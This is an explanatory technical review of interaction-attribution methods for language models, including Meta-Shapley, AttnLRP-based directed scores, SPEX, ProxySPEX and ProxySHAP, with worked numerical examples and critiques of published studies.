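Baniecki, Fumagalli and Biecek also trained a transformer with one layer, one attention head and 760 parameters to add or subtract two integers between −9 and 9. They trained it to recognise a mask token and to output 0 when all three positions are masked. We can check interaction scores on a model like this because we know what the right answers should be.

For the input 3 − (−5), the model outputs 8.02. If only the 3 is visible, the best guess is 3, since the unknown second number is zero on average. If only the −5 is visible, the best guess is 0, because it could be either added or subtracted. If only the minus sign is visible, the best guess is also 0. The minus sign and the −5 together add 5. So the 3 should have an effect of its own, the other two tokens should have none, and the interaction between the minus sign and the −5 should be 5.

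| Method | 3 alone | Minus alone | −5 alone | Minus → −5 | −5 → minus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Shapley | 3.48 | −0.01 | −0.32 | 2.69 | 2.69 |
| Meta-IG | 3.48 | −0.01 | −0.32 | 2.47 | 2.86 |
| Integrated Hessians | 3.42 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Meta-AttnLRP | 0.33 | −0.06 | −0.59 | 2.06 | −1.62 |

Meta-Shapley and Meta-IG come close, with their two directions adding up to 5.38 and 5.33, respectively. The remaining errors probably come from the model, which is nearly perfect on complete sums but seems less accurate on masked ones. Integrated Hessians give an interaction of only 3.04 and assign much of the rest to the two tokens individually.

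Meta-AttnLRP, the version based on the relevance propagation method AttnLRP, gives very different results. The minus sign raises the attribution of the −5 by 2.06, but the −5 lowers the attribution of the minus sign by 1.62. The two directions add up to 0.44, less than a tenth of the joint effect. The 3 adds 3 to the result but gets an own effect of only 0.33. The problem is already present in AttnLRP's scores for the three tokens, which are 0.45, −1.61 and 1.54. They add up to 0.38, although the output is about 8.

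Baniecki and colleagues present these results as complementary and explain why AttnLRP gives the minus sign and the −5 opposite signs. But the same pair in the same model has equal directed scores under one method, slightly unequal scores under another and scores of opposite sign under a third. For this pair, at least, the direction depends mostly on the attribution method. The Gemma 3 study used only AttnLRP, so the directions it reports might differ under another method.

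### Other directed scores

Earlier directed indices are computed from v instead of from attributions. *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions* (Masoomi, Hill and colleagues, 2023) defined the bivariate Shapley value, which measures how much token A matters when token B is present. It uses the ordinary Shapley formula for A but keeps only the coalitions that contain B. For a two-token prompt, the importance of A given B is ½[v(both) − v(B)], and the importance of B given A is ½[v(both) − v(A)].

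Masoomi and colleagues give the example of the review "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful", which a recurrent neural network classified as negative. The ordinary Shapley value of "surprisingly" was negative, so the word counted against this classification. But "surprisingly" had no influence when "worst" was present, while "worst" kept its influence when "surprisingly" was present. "Worst" and "awful" each removed the other's influence, so Masoomi and colleagues call them mutually redundant. A symmetric score would not directly show this difference between one-way and mutual redundancy.

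However, the difference between the two directions contains no information about the joint effect. Subtracting one formula from the other cancels v(both) and leaves ½[v(A) − v(B)]. For "never fails", where v was −1 with only "never", −2 with only "fails" and +2 with both, "never" scores 2 given "fails" and "fails" scores 1.5 given "never". The difference of 0.5 arises only because "fails" alone lowers v more than "never" alone does, so it is not evidence that "never" acts on "fails". It would be the same if the two words together scored +20 or −20. With more tokens, the difference becomes a weighted sum of v(T, A) − v(T, B) over sets T of other tokens, which still excludes every coalition containing both A and B.

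Lu, Ma and Zhang (2023), in *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions*, define the asymmetric Shapley interaction value as A's marginal effect with B minus its marginal effect without B, averaged over contexts. They report that in a BERT sentiment classifier, "might" influences "not" more strongly than the other way round in the sentence "you might not buy the ideas". But for two single tokens, each term in their formula is the pairwise difference Δ(A, B | T). Swapping A and B changes neither this difference nor the weights, so an exact calculation would give both directions the same score. The reported asymmetry must therefore have come from the estimation, which used 500 random samples.

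Lu and colleagues also tested whether their scores identify influential words. They used the PageRank algorithm to rank the words by their incoming connections, then deleted the top 20%. On short film reviews, this lowered the probability of a RoBERTa classifier's prediction by 0.43 on average, compared with 0.07 to 0.13 for five other interaction methods. But this test doesn't check whether the directions of the connections are correct. The size of the lead also depends on how they filled the masked positions when calculating the scores. The drop was 0.43 with random words from the training data and 0.17 with padding tokens.

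*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) defines a similar asymmetric interaction, arguing that symmetric scores miss imbalances between words. Asymmetric Shapley values are a different method, in which the analyst assumes the direction instead of measuring it. As *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) explains, the analyst uses causal knowledge to decide which orderings of the inputs count, and the method credits each interaction to whichever input comes last. If "never" always comes first, it gets −1 and "fails" gets +3. If "fails" always comes first, it gets −2 and "never" gets +4.

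### The Gemma 3 study

The Gemma 3 study covered models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The researchers gave each model 21 short prompts. The tasks included summarising or classifying a text and checking a contract clause, a piece of code or a laboratory procedure. One prompt was an attempt to make the model ignore its earlier instructions and reveal its system prompt. Many prompts depend on a combination of words, such as a negation or a phrase whose meaning differs from that of its parts. People labelled two to four interacting pairs in each prompt.

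Each model generated a response of up to 100 tokens. At every step, the researchers used AttnLRP to attribute the logit of the chosen token to the prompt, then averaged the scores over all steps. They applied the Metagame to these attributions with only prompt tokens as players, so the results don't measure how one part of the response influenced another.

Exact Shapley values are practical to compute only for fewer than about 20 tokens. For the longer prompts here, the researchers estimated them by fitting a regression to 32(n − 1) coalitions, an approach similar to LIME's. They sampled coalitions in complementary pairs, a standard way to reduce noise. For one target in a 30-token prompt, they sampled 928 of about 540 million possible coalitions. Each coalition requires an attribution for every generated token, so a 100-token response takes up to 92,800 attributions.

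One prompt asks whether a recipe containing "honey butter" suits a vegan guest. AttnLRP alone ranked "recipe", "vegan" and "butter" highest. Meta-AttnLRP added two strong interactions, "is" → "vegan" and "honey" → "butter", which Baniecki and colleagues describe as key to the model's comprehension. That is plausible, but a simpler explanation for the second interaction is that a response explaining the verdict probably repeats the phrase "honey butter", and the two words together help the model predict it. For the verdict alone, we would expect the words to be redundant, because either ingredient makes the dish unsuitable for most vegans. An average over the whole response mixes the two effects.

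"Not" and "bad" also interacted in one prompt, as did "false" and "positive" in a sentence about a patient relieved by a biopsy result. In both cases the phrase means nearly the opposite of its second word, or at least implies the opposite. These are the most convincing examples, because a list of single-token scores would not show this reversal. The study also found negative interactions between two copies of the same word, such as "patient" or "market", which fits redundancy, since the second copy can partly replace the first.

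The clearest example of a directed interaction comes from a radiology report stating that a scan "shows no evidence of pulmonary embolism". Including "embolism" increased the attribution of "pulmonary", but including "pulmonary" reduced the attribution of "embolism". One reading is that "pulmonary" means little without "embolism", while "embolism" already conveys most of the meaning and loses some attribution when "pulmonary" is present. However, Meta-AttnLRP produced the same pattern of opposite signs for the minus sign and the −5, where the true joint effect was positive. Running Meta-Shapley or Meta-IG on the same prompt would help show whether the pattern is specific to AttnLRP.

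"Embolism" → "pulmonary" means that the contribution of "pulmonary" to the response depends on whether "embolism" is present. It doesn't mean that information flows from "embolism" to "pulmonary" inside the model. In a text prompt, Gemma's attention lets each position receive information only from earlier ones, and "embolism" comes after "pulmonary". The model may combine the two words only at a later position in the prompt, or when it generates its answer.

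The researchers found no significant differences between model sizes, but they did find a difference between base and instruction-tuned models. They attribute it to base models misunderstanding some prompts and giving wrong answers. The smallest instruction-tuned model also misunderstood one of the example prompts. If a model ignores the question, its interaction scores explain a different kind of response, so the difference between base and tuned models may have little to do with how they combine words. A later section covers other comparisons of base and tuned models.

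### Word pieces and the recall test

Some strong interactions in the study are trivial. In the radiology prompt, "class" and "ify" had one of the main interactions because Gemma's tokenizer splits "Classify" in two. "Summar" and "ize" interacted in another prompt. The two pieces depend on each other because masking "ify" turns the instruction into "Class the radiology impression". Any model whose tokenizer splits words will have interactions like this, however simple its reasoning.

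This could affect many of the results, since at least five of the 21 prompts begin with "Classify" or "Summarize". Pairs of pieces from the same word can also push more interesting pairs down the ranking. Treating all the pieces of a word as one player and adding up their attributions solves both problems. The interaction between the pieces then becomes part of the word's own effect, and the game has fewer players, which saves computation.

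Many of the other highlighted pairs are also adjacent in the text, such as "chest" and "CT", "market" and "crash", "system" and "prompt", and "sodium" and "metal". A method that ranked every pair of adjacent tokens above all other pairs would find these without running a model. Including it as a baseline would show how much Meta-AttnLRP adds.

The study instead compares Meta-AttnLRP with plain AttnLRP on recall, the proportion of labelled pairs that appear among each method's highest-ranked pairs. The paper plots recall as curves without stating the numbers in the text, so it is hard to say how large any advantage is. There are also two reasons to expect the comparison to favour the directed scores.

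First, the baseline scores a pair by adding the signed AttnLRP scores of its two tokens, so two important tokens whose scores have opposite signs cancel out. In the arithmetic model, the minus sign and the −5 would get −1.61 + 1.54 = −0.07, the score closest to zero of the three pairs, although they are the only pair with a substantial interaction. Adding absolute values would avoid the cancellation, but a sum of single-token scores still can't detect an interaction.

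Second, each pair has two directed scores, and the recall rule ranks the larger one among all n(n − 1) directed scores, so every pair has two chances to rank highly. Suppose the scores were random and a pair counted as found if it reached the top 10%. A pair with two independent scores would be found 19% of the time, compared with 10% for a pair with the same score in both directions. Ranking each pair once, by its larger directed score, would remove this advantage.

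The number of pairs is small too, at two to four per prompt and between 42 and 84 in total. If a method found half of 60 pairs, the 95% margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, even if every pair were independent. The lack of a significant difference between model sizes is therefore weak evidence that size doesn't matter. The labels also record which words people expect to interact. If a model reaches its answer in a different way, an accurate method should give some of the labelled pairs low scores, which would lower its recall.

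Baniecki and colleagues call their language-model analysis an "illustrative application of a few exemplary prompts" and say that a rigorous comparison would need tests of faithfulness, such as adding or deleting pairs of tokens and measuring how the output changes.

The evidence is stronger for vision-language encoders, which score how well a caption matches an image. One test uses images that combine up to four known objects and checks whether a method connects the right words to the right objects. For the encoder CLIP, attention-based scores reached 0.25 with four objects, and applying the Metagame to them raised this to 0.90. A separate check compared three ways of masking words: removing them, blocking attention and substituting a filler. The choice changed the results by at most 0.05 across the encoders tested. But captions are short enough for exact Shapley values, and these models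 don't generate text, so neither result shows that the Gemma scores are equally reliable.

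## Finding interactions in long prompts

A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Even at one model run per triple and ten runs a second, testing the triples would take about six months. Methods such as Faith-Shap list every set of tokens up to a maximum size, and Kang and colleagues put their practical limit at about 20 inputs. For longer prompts, researchers can either score fewer, larger units, such as sentences or whole instructions, or assume something about the interactions that makes the strong ones easier to find. SPEX assumes that only a few interactions are strong (sparsity). Its successor, ProxySPEX, also assumes that when a large set of tokens matters, its smaller subsets matter too (hierarchy).

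### Scoring components instead of tokens

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) divided the system prompt of an AI agent, a model that works in several steps, into five blocks: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each block is a paragraph of 258 to 447 characters. Five blocks have only 32 coalitions, so Liu ran them all, giving Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 100 questions each time from HotpotQA, a dataset whose answers require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The value function was the average F1 score, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1.

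The tool-use block alone scored higher than all five blocks together, 0.284 against 0.210. Over ten repetitions, the averages were 0.233 and 0.177. Because Liu published all 32 scores, we can calculate the Möbius coefficients. The table lists them for three of the blocks, with planning and memory absent.

| Blocks present | Average score | Möbius coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.047 | 0.047 |
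| Tool use | 0.284 | +0.237 |
| Reasoning | 0.099 | +0.052 |
| Reflection | 0.050 | +0.003 |
| Tool use and reasoning | 0.217 | −0.119 |
| Tool use and reflection | 0.212 | −0.075 |
| Reasoning and reflection | 0.054 | −0.048 |
| All three | 0.271 | +0.174 |

Each pair of blocks interferes, but combining all three recovers most of the loss. Without the three-way coefficient (0.175 before rounding), the predicted score for all three would be 0.097 instead of 0.271. Liu calls this synergy exploratory. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.004 to 0.352, and other results in the paper give more reason to doubt it. With tool use present, the interaction between reasoning and reflection is 0.126 in the single run behind the table, but 0.045 in the averages over ten runs. The published scores for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model give a three-way coefficient of −0.054, and Liu found a value near zero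 on a set of maths problems.

Liu also fitted equations to the 32 scores. An equation with only single-block effects had an R² of 0.916 on the scores used to fit it and 0.872 on scores left out of the fit. Adding all ten pairwise interactions lowered the R² on left-out scores to 0.748, and Liu concludes that the blocks' effects are mostly additive. However, the tool-use block contains the command for submitting an answer, so runs without it nearly always fail, and its presence alone explains about 86% of the variation in the 32 scores. The good additive fit is therefore weak evidence of how the other four blocks combine.

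*Investigating Linguistic Steering* (Malmqvist, 2026) estimated Shapley values for 100 randomly chosen adjectives that an instruction could ask a model to follow, such as "academic" or "sarcastic". The value function was 1 if the model answered a multiple-choice question correctly and 0 otherwise. The study covered five models and 285 questions, with 200 coalitions per question. That is only two yes-or-no outcomes per adjective, so the estimates for a single question are very noisy. This may partly explain why the rankings of adjectives for the same model on two sets of questions were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.002 for Phi-3 and 0.019 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

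To study interactions, Malmqvist took each model's five most influential adjectives, kept one in the prompt and recalculated the Shapley values of the others. If there are only two adjectives, keeping one changes the other's Shapley value by half their pairwise interaction. The paper reports that adjectives amplify, weaken or reverse each other's effects in GPT-4o mini. But the evidence it discusses in most detail is the correlation between two adjectives' scores across questions. This doesn't measure interaction, because two adjectives can help on the same questions without either changing the other's effect.

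The interaction tests took 142,500 calls per model, out of about 1.4 million for the whole study. Five adjectives have 32 coalitions, so running each one once per question would have taken 9,120 calls and given every Möbius coefficient. Repeated calls reduce noise from sampled responses, but the tests cover far fewer distinct prompts than calls.

Both studies explain average performance on a task rather than a single response. An average can hide interactions that help on some questions and hurt on others. In Liu's data, the three-way coefficient had a standard deviation of 0.89 across questions, five times its average, so the average is of very little use for explaining any particular answer.

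Components can also explain a single answer. In *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) asked Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B to complete "3+2=". Before the question they placed at most one of seven instructions and any combination of ten worked examples, five of which were wrong. They ran all 8,192 possible prompts and measured how much each one changed the probability of "5" compared with the question alone. Single-component effects explained 72% of the variation for Mistral and 77% for GPT-OSS. Because they covered every prompt and read the probability directly, the results had no sampling noise, so almost all of the remaining variation must come from interactions on that scale.

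Larger units have an obvious cost, because a study can't find interactions between words in the same unit, such as "never" and "fails".

### How SPEX searches for a few large interactions

SPEX keeps small units and describes the model's output with Fourier coefficients instead of Möbius coefficients. For each token i, let mᵢ be 1 if the token is present and 0 if it is masked, and let χᵢ = (−1)^mᵢ. A present token therefore has χ = −1 and a masked one has χ = +1. For a set of tokens T, multiply their values to get χ_T, which is −1 if an odd number of the tokens are present and +1 otherwise. The Fourier coefficient F(T) is the average of χ_T × v over all 2ⁿ masked versions of the prompt. Adding the coefficients back together gives the output:

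v(m) = Σ F(T) χ_T(m), summed over all sets T

For the tokens "never" and "fails", v was 0 with both masked, −1 with only "never" present, −2 with only "fails" present and +2 with both present. The Fourier coefficients are −0.25 for the empty set, −0.75 for "never", −0.25 for "fails" and 1.25 for the pair. A negative coefficient for a single token means that restoring it raises v on average. Restoring "never" changes v by −1 when "fails" is masked and by +4 when "fails" is present. The average change, 1.5, is the Banzhaf value of "never" and equals −2 times its Fourier coefficient.

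Möbius coefficients follow from the Fourier ones:

I(S) = (−2)^|S| × Σ F(T), summed over all sets T that contain S

For the pair, this gives 4 × 1.25 = 5, as before.

Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier form because its coefficients are less sensitive to noise. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens and each of its 1,024 outputs has an independent error of about 0.1. A Fourier coefficient averages all the outputs, so its error is about 0.003. The Möbius coefficient of all ten tokens adds and subtracts the same outputs without dividing, so its error is about 3.2. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* mentions a search for Möbius coefficients that takes about nK log n steps when K of them are large. Several of SPEX's creators designed that algorithm and report that noise makes it fail in practice. The Fourier form helps with the search, but it doesn't make an AND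 interaction among many tokens easier to measure. Converting the ten-token Fourier coefficient back to a Möbius coefficient multiplies its error by 1,024, which returns it to about 3.2.

SPEX then works as follows:

1. Choose eight random groups of tokens. Build a mask from every combination of these groups, keeping a token if it belongs to an odd number of the groups in the combination. This gives 2⁸ = 256 masks.
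2. Run the model on all 256 masked prompts and calculate the Fourier transform of the outputs. The result is only 256 numbers, so each is the sum of a huge number of the original coefficients. This collision is called aliasing. If just one coefficient in a sum is large, the sum is close to that coefficient.
3. Find out which set of tokens the large coefficient belongs to. To do this, choose a pattern of tokens and flip them in all 256 masks, so that present ones become masked and vice versa. Then run the model again. The coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the flipped tokens.
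4. Repeat step 3 with other patterns. Treat the resulting list of sign changes as a message that noise has partly garbled, and use an error-correcting code to work out the set.
5. Subtract each coefficient found in this way from every sum it contributed to. This may leave another coefficient alone in its sum. Continue until nothing new can be decoded.
6. Add up the recovered coefficients to form a surrogate function, which predicts the output on any mask without running the model.

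Step 2 works only if large coefficients are rare. If 100 of them are spread at random over 256 sums, about 68% will be the only large coefficient in their sum. SPEX uses three independent choices of groups, so about 97% will be alone in at least one of them. Subtracting the coefficients already found from the sums then isolates some of the others.

The patterns in step 3 must give different small sets of tokens different sign changes. Suppose the tokens are numbered in binary, and each pattern flips every token with a 1 in a particular position. Three patterns are enough to tell eight single tokens apart, but the pair of tokens 3 and 5 (011 and 101) produces the same sign changes as token 6 (110). SPEX avoids this by taking its patterns from a BCH code, an error-correcting code that gives small sets different sign changes and tolerates some wrong signs. With the setting t = 5, decoding is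 guaranteed when the number of tokens in the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most 5. That allows three wrong signs for a pair and none for a set of five. SPEX also tries alternatives for the least certain signs, so it sometimes succeeds beyond that limit.

The total number of runs is about

C × 2^b × t × log₂ n

where C = 3 is the number of repetitions, b = 8 is the number of groups and n is the number of tokens. In the experiments this came to 21,504 runs for prompts of 12 to 36 units and 43,008 for prompts of 974 to 1,992. The cost barely depends on length, but it is high from the start. Up to 14 units, running every coalition would be cheaper. For short prompts Kang and colleagues suggest listing the possible sets and fitting their Fourier coefficients with LASSO instead.

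### How well SPEX reconstructs a model's output

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT, a small encoder classifier, and on two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and DROP, with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The units were sentences for HotpotQA and words for DROP, whose questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a passage. For Llama, they based v on the log-probability of the model's original answer and prompted the model to keep its answers as short as possible.

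Kang and colleagues measured reconstruction accuracy as R² on 10,000 new random maskings of each prompt. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average output. The table compares SPEX with the better of LIME and Banzhaf values, which both score units separately. It also compares SPEX with the best method that lists all interactions up to some order, where they could run one.

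| Data and model | Units in prompt | Separate scores | All sets listed | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, DistilBERT | 8–15 words | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, DistilBERT | 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Reviews, DistilBERT | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | not feasible | 0.71 |
| DROP, Llama | 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP, Llama | 256–511 words | 0.44 | not feasible | 0.48 |
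| DROP, Llama | 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | not feasible | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA, Llama | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, Llama | 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA, Llama | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | not feasible | 0.63 |

Including interactions makes a large difference for short prompts. With 8 to 15 sentences, separate scores explain 38% of the variation in Llama's output, while SPEX explains 87%. SPEX still works when listing every set becomes impossible, but it isn't consistently more accurate than listing, and it does slightly worse on HotpotQA with 16 to 31 sentences.

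On long prompts, SPEX's advantage over separate scores shrinks to between 0.04 and 0.10 in the three longest Llama groups in the table. SPEX also leaves about a third to a half of the variation in those groups unexplained. On the longest DROP passages, it recovered an average of 36 coefficients, far fewer than the number of words. Most of the passage may not affect Llama's response, or the search may have missed many smaller effects. The unexplained variation suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

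HotpotQA allows another check because people have marked the sentences needed to answer each question. Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest interactions for each prompt, calculated the share of sentences in each interaction that were marked, and averaged these shares. SPEX had a higher average than Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf with maximum order 3, whatever the number of masks. In one prompt of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found consisted of exactly the three marked sentences.

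This example is impressive, since a prompt of that length has 341,376 possible triples. The average score is less informative, because a set containing a single marked sentence counts as a perfect match. A method can do well by finding the relevant sentences without finding which ones interact. As with the labelled pairs in the Gemma 3 study, Llama may also be able to respond without everything people marked, since it may have learned some of the facts in training.

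SPEX needs only a model's outputs, so Kang and colleagues could also apply it to GPT-4o mini, a closed model, in a case study discussed in a later section.

### How ProxySPEX uses fewer runs

Tens of thousands of runs per prompt are too many for large models. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number by looking for hierarchy. They ran SPEX until its R² exceeded 0.9 and listed the token sets with the largest Fourier coefficients. They scored each set by the fraction of its direct subsets (those with one token removed) that were also on the list, then averaged the scores to get a subset rate. For example, if the list contains the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, the last set scores ½ because {1} is on the list but {3} is not. The others score 1, so the subset rate is 7/8. On real inputs, the rate stayed above 80% for every list length they tried.

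The figure comes from tests on 20 film reviews with DistilBERT and 20 captioned images with CLIP, not from an instruction-tuned model. The measure is also easy to satisfy. The only direct subset of a single token is the empty set, whose coefficient is the average output and is usually large, so single tokens almost always score 1. A list made up mostly of single tokens therefore has a high rate regardless of its pairs and triples. A stricter measure, which requires every subset to be on the list, fell somewhat as the list grew longer.

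ProxySPEX replaces the designed masks and the decoder with a standard machine learning model called gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree here is a series of questions about whether particular tokens are present, with a predicted output at the end of each path. Boosting fits many small trees in turn, each one correcting the errors of those before it. The method has three steps and an optional fourth:

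1. Mask each token with probability ½, run the language model, and repeat for a few thousand masks.
2. Train the trees to predict the language model's output from the mask.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees and keep the largest. About 200 were enough to preserve nearly all of the accuracy on the film reviews and captions.
4. If it improves predictions on held-out masks, refit the sizes of these coefficients to the original outputs.

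Step 3 is exact and needs no further runs. For example, a tree might split first on "never" and then on "fails", with the four outputs 0, −1, −2 and +2. At each split, the coefficients that don't involve the token are the average of the two branches' values, and those that do are half the difference (masked minus present). On the branch where "never" is masked, the outputs for "fails" masked and present are 0 and −2, so the average is −1 and half the difference is 1. On the branch where "never" is present, the outputs are −1 and 2, which give 0.5 and −1.5. Combining the two branches the same way gives −0.25 for the empty set, −0.75 for "never", −0.25 for "fails" and 1.25 for the pair, the same coefficients as before.

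On the reviews and captions, ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. It was only about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. The savings also depend on the length of the text. Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n masks, which is about 4,900 to 19,700 for a 300-word text. For 1,000 words, the highest setting would require about 80,000 masks, more than SPEX used at that length.

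The ProxySPEX paper also tested instruction-tuned Llama models on 50 HotpotQA prompts of 64 to 128 sentences and 50 DROP prompts of 256 to 512 words. The main text lists two 8-billion-parameter versions, but the appendix lists the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 for both datasets, so it is unclear which models the results describe. On both datasets, ProxySPEX reconstructed the outputs better than LASSO fitted on single units, and it was better at choosing which units to remove to change the output most. SPEX didn't beat LASSO on the removal test for either dataset, because it had too few masks. Across all four datasets, ProxySPEX's accuracy was about 15% to 25% higher than LASSO's. The method also works on parts of the network, and a later section covers its results for attention heads.

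The main risk is that the trees approximate the language model poorly. Butler and colleagues tested this with artificial functions made of ten random five-input interactions, with no effects from smaller sets of inputs. The trees did badly because the fitting algorithm adds one split at a time, and in such a function no single split improves the prediction.

### Extracting Shapley and Banzhaf interactions from trees

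*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) also uses trees but does not compute Fourier coefficients. Its method, ProxySHAP, treats each path through a tree as a condition that some tokens are present and others masked. In the example, the path where "never" is present and "fails" is masked contributes −1 × m₁(1 − m₂) = −m₁ + m₁m₂. Adding up all the paths gives −m₁ − 2m₂ + 5m₁m₂, whose weights are the Möbius coefficients. ProxySHAP computes Shapley, Banzhaf and other interaction indices using a formula for each path. The time needed to compute one interaction grows with the number of nodes in the trees, whereas Fourier extraction in the worst case takes four times as long for each extra level of depth.

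These scores are computed from the trees, which never match the language model exactly. Interaction indices are additive, so the true scores equal the trees' scores plus the interaction indices of the errors (v minus the trees' prediction). ProxySHAP can estimate this second term from the masks it already has and add it to the trees' scores. With enough masks, the corrected scores approach the true ones. But for a maximum order k of 2 or more, the variance of the correction can grow in proportion to n^(k−1) divided by the number of masks. In tests, the correction often made the estimates worse for larger inputs.

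Thies and colleagues therefore recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 inputs, or when the number of masks is far larger than n^(k−1), which is a million for triples in a 1,000-token prompt. In practice, anyone studying a long prompt has to use the uncorrected scores and accept any errors from the trees.

Across 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method that lists all interactions. It also ran on inputs with more than 1,000 features. Measuring these errors requires knowing the true interactions, which for large inputs are known only in special cases, such as artificial functions or models made of trees. Thies and colleagues acknowledge that testing on tree models may favour a proxy made of trees, but ProxySHAP also had lower errors than the other two methods on other kinds of model.

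The open-source library shapiq, built for Shapley interactions, includes most of these methods. Thies and colleagues used it for their experiments, and *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it also includes SPEX and ProxySPEX. Having the methods in one library makes it easier to run several on the same masked outputs and see which interactions they all find.

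### How much of the hierarchy comes from the basis

The subset rate above 80% seems to say that language models build large interactions out of smaller ones. But it describes Fourier coefficients, and a pure AND interaction looks different in that form. Since mᵢ = (1 − χᵢ)/2, two tokens that matter only together have the function

m₁m₂ = (1 − χ₁ − χ₂ + χ₁₂)/4

where χ₁₂ = χ₁χ₂. The only non-zero Möbius coefficient is 1, for the pair. In Fourier form, each token also has a coefficient of its own, −¼, as large as the pair's. This is because a Fourier coefficient averages over all the masks. Restoring token 1 does nothing when token 2 is masked and adds 1 when it is present, so on average it adds ½.

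The same happens with larger sets. An AND interaction of size c among k tokens gives every subset of those tokens a Fourier coefficient of size c/2^k. For "take it easy", where only the triple matters, all eight coefficients have size ⅛. A prompt with five separate phrases like this one has five non-zero Möbius coefficients, one for each triple. None of the pairs within these triples has a non-zero Möbius coefficient, so the subset rate is 0%. The same function has 36 non-zero Fourier coefficients and a subset rate of 100%. OR interactions also give every subset a non-zero Fourier coefficient.

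The reverse can also happen. Suppose v is 1 when two tokens are both present or both masked, and −1 when only one is present. This function is χ₁₂, so its only nonzero Fourier coefficient is the one for the pair. Its Möbius coefficients are −2 for each token and +4 for the pair, which looks like a hierarchy. So whether a model appears hierarchical depends on the basis, the set of simple functions a researcher uses to describe its output.

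We would therefore expect a high subset rate from a model that uses a few AND and OR rules, whether or not those rules build on smaller ones. The rate does rule out a model dominated by functions like χ₁₂, which depend only on whether the number of present tokens is odd or even, but few people would expect words to work that way. The rate is better evidence about the search method than about the model. Trees can find "take it easy" because restoring any one of its words raises v by ¼ on average, which gives them a useful first split. The artificial functions they failed on were made of five-input versions of χ₁₂.

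Researchers would have to calculate the subset rate from Möbius coefficients to find out whether the smaller sets matter in their own right. They couldn't safely get these by converting a shortened list of Fourier coefficients, because the formula adds part of each recovered coefficient to all of its subsets. For one recovered triple, they could run the model directly on its eight coalitions. Some methods also build in the hierarchy. Lauziere and colleagues add an interaction to their equation only if all of its lower-order terms are already there, so their equations would be hierarchical for any model.

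The claim that large interactions involve only a few tokens also depends on the choice of basis. Suppose eight words of an instruction add 4 to v only when all eight are present. Each of their 256 Fourier coefficients has a size of about 0.016. A word that always adds 0.2 has a coefficient of size 0.1, so it would rank far above the instruction, and a list of the 200 largest coefficients could omit the instruction. The instruction's coefficients are so small because, when each word has a 50% chance of being masked, all eight survive in only one prompt out of 256. In the full prompt, masking any one of the eight lowers v by 4, so leave-one-out would rank all eight above the other word.

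## Checking whether an interaction score is right

An interaction score can be wrong because the method inaccurately describes how the model behaves on masked prompts, or because that behaviour is a poor guide to how the model handles the original prompt. Most available tests check only for the first problem, and a method can pass one of them and fail another.

### Predicting new masked outputs

Reconstruction accuracy, the R² on new random maskings, tests a list of effects as a whole. A high R² shows that the list summarises the model's behaviour on that kind of masked prompt, but individual scores in the list can still be wrong.

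In "take it easy", v was 1 with all three words present and 0 otherwise. Fitting single words and pairs to all eight maskings with equal weight gives a constant of 1/8, −1/4 for each word and 1/2 for each pair. This fit is off by exactly 1/8 on every output, which gives an R² of 0.86. The 1/2 for "take it" is correct as an average over prompts with and without "easy", but the pair has no effect when "easy" is absent, and the same holds for the other two pairs. The R² doesn't show this difference.

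R² also depends on how many tokens the masks keep. The previous section's eight-word instruction added 4 to v only when all eight words were present. Suppose the prompt also has 50 words that each add 0.2, and a surrogate gets those 50 right but leaves out the instruction. If the masks remove each word with 50% probability, the whole instruction remains in only about one in 256 masked prompts, and the surrogate's R² is 0.89. If they remove each word with 10% probability, the instruction remains in 43% of masked prompts, and R² falls to about −0.7, much worse than always predicting the average.

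Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, make the masking rate an explicit choice for models that match images with captions. They keep each token with probability p and fit single-token and pairwise scores to the model's outputs. Scores fitted with p = 0.7 better predicted the output when up to half of the input was missing, and scores fitted with p = 0.3 were better when more was missing. Light masking matters more for explaining a response to the full prompt, and it also produces less unusual prompts.

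### Deletion and insertion tests

In a deletion test, the researcher removes the highest-scoring tokens first and records how fast v falls. An insertion test starts from the fully masked prompt and restores those tokens first. Pairwise scores need a different procedure because they don't rank tokens in a single order. For each size k, Baniecki and colleagues use the scores to predict which set of k tokens has the highest v and which has the lowest. They then run the model on both sets and add up the differences:

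test score = Σ [v(predicted best set of k tokens) − v(predicted worst set of k tokens)], summed over all k

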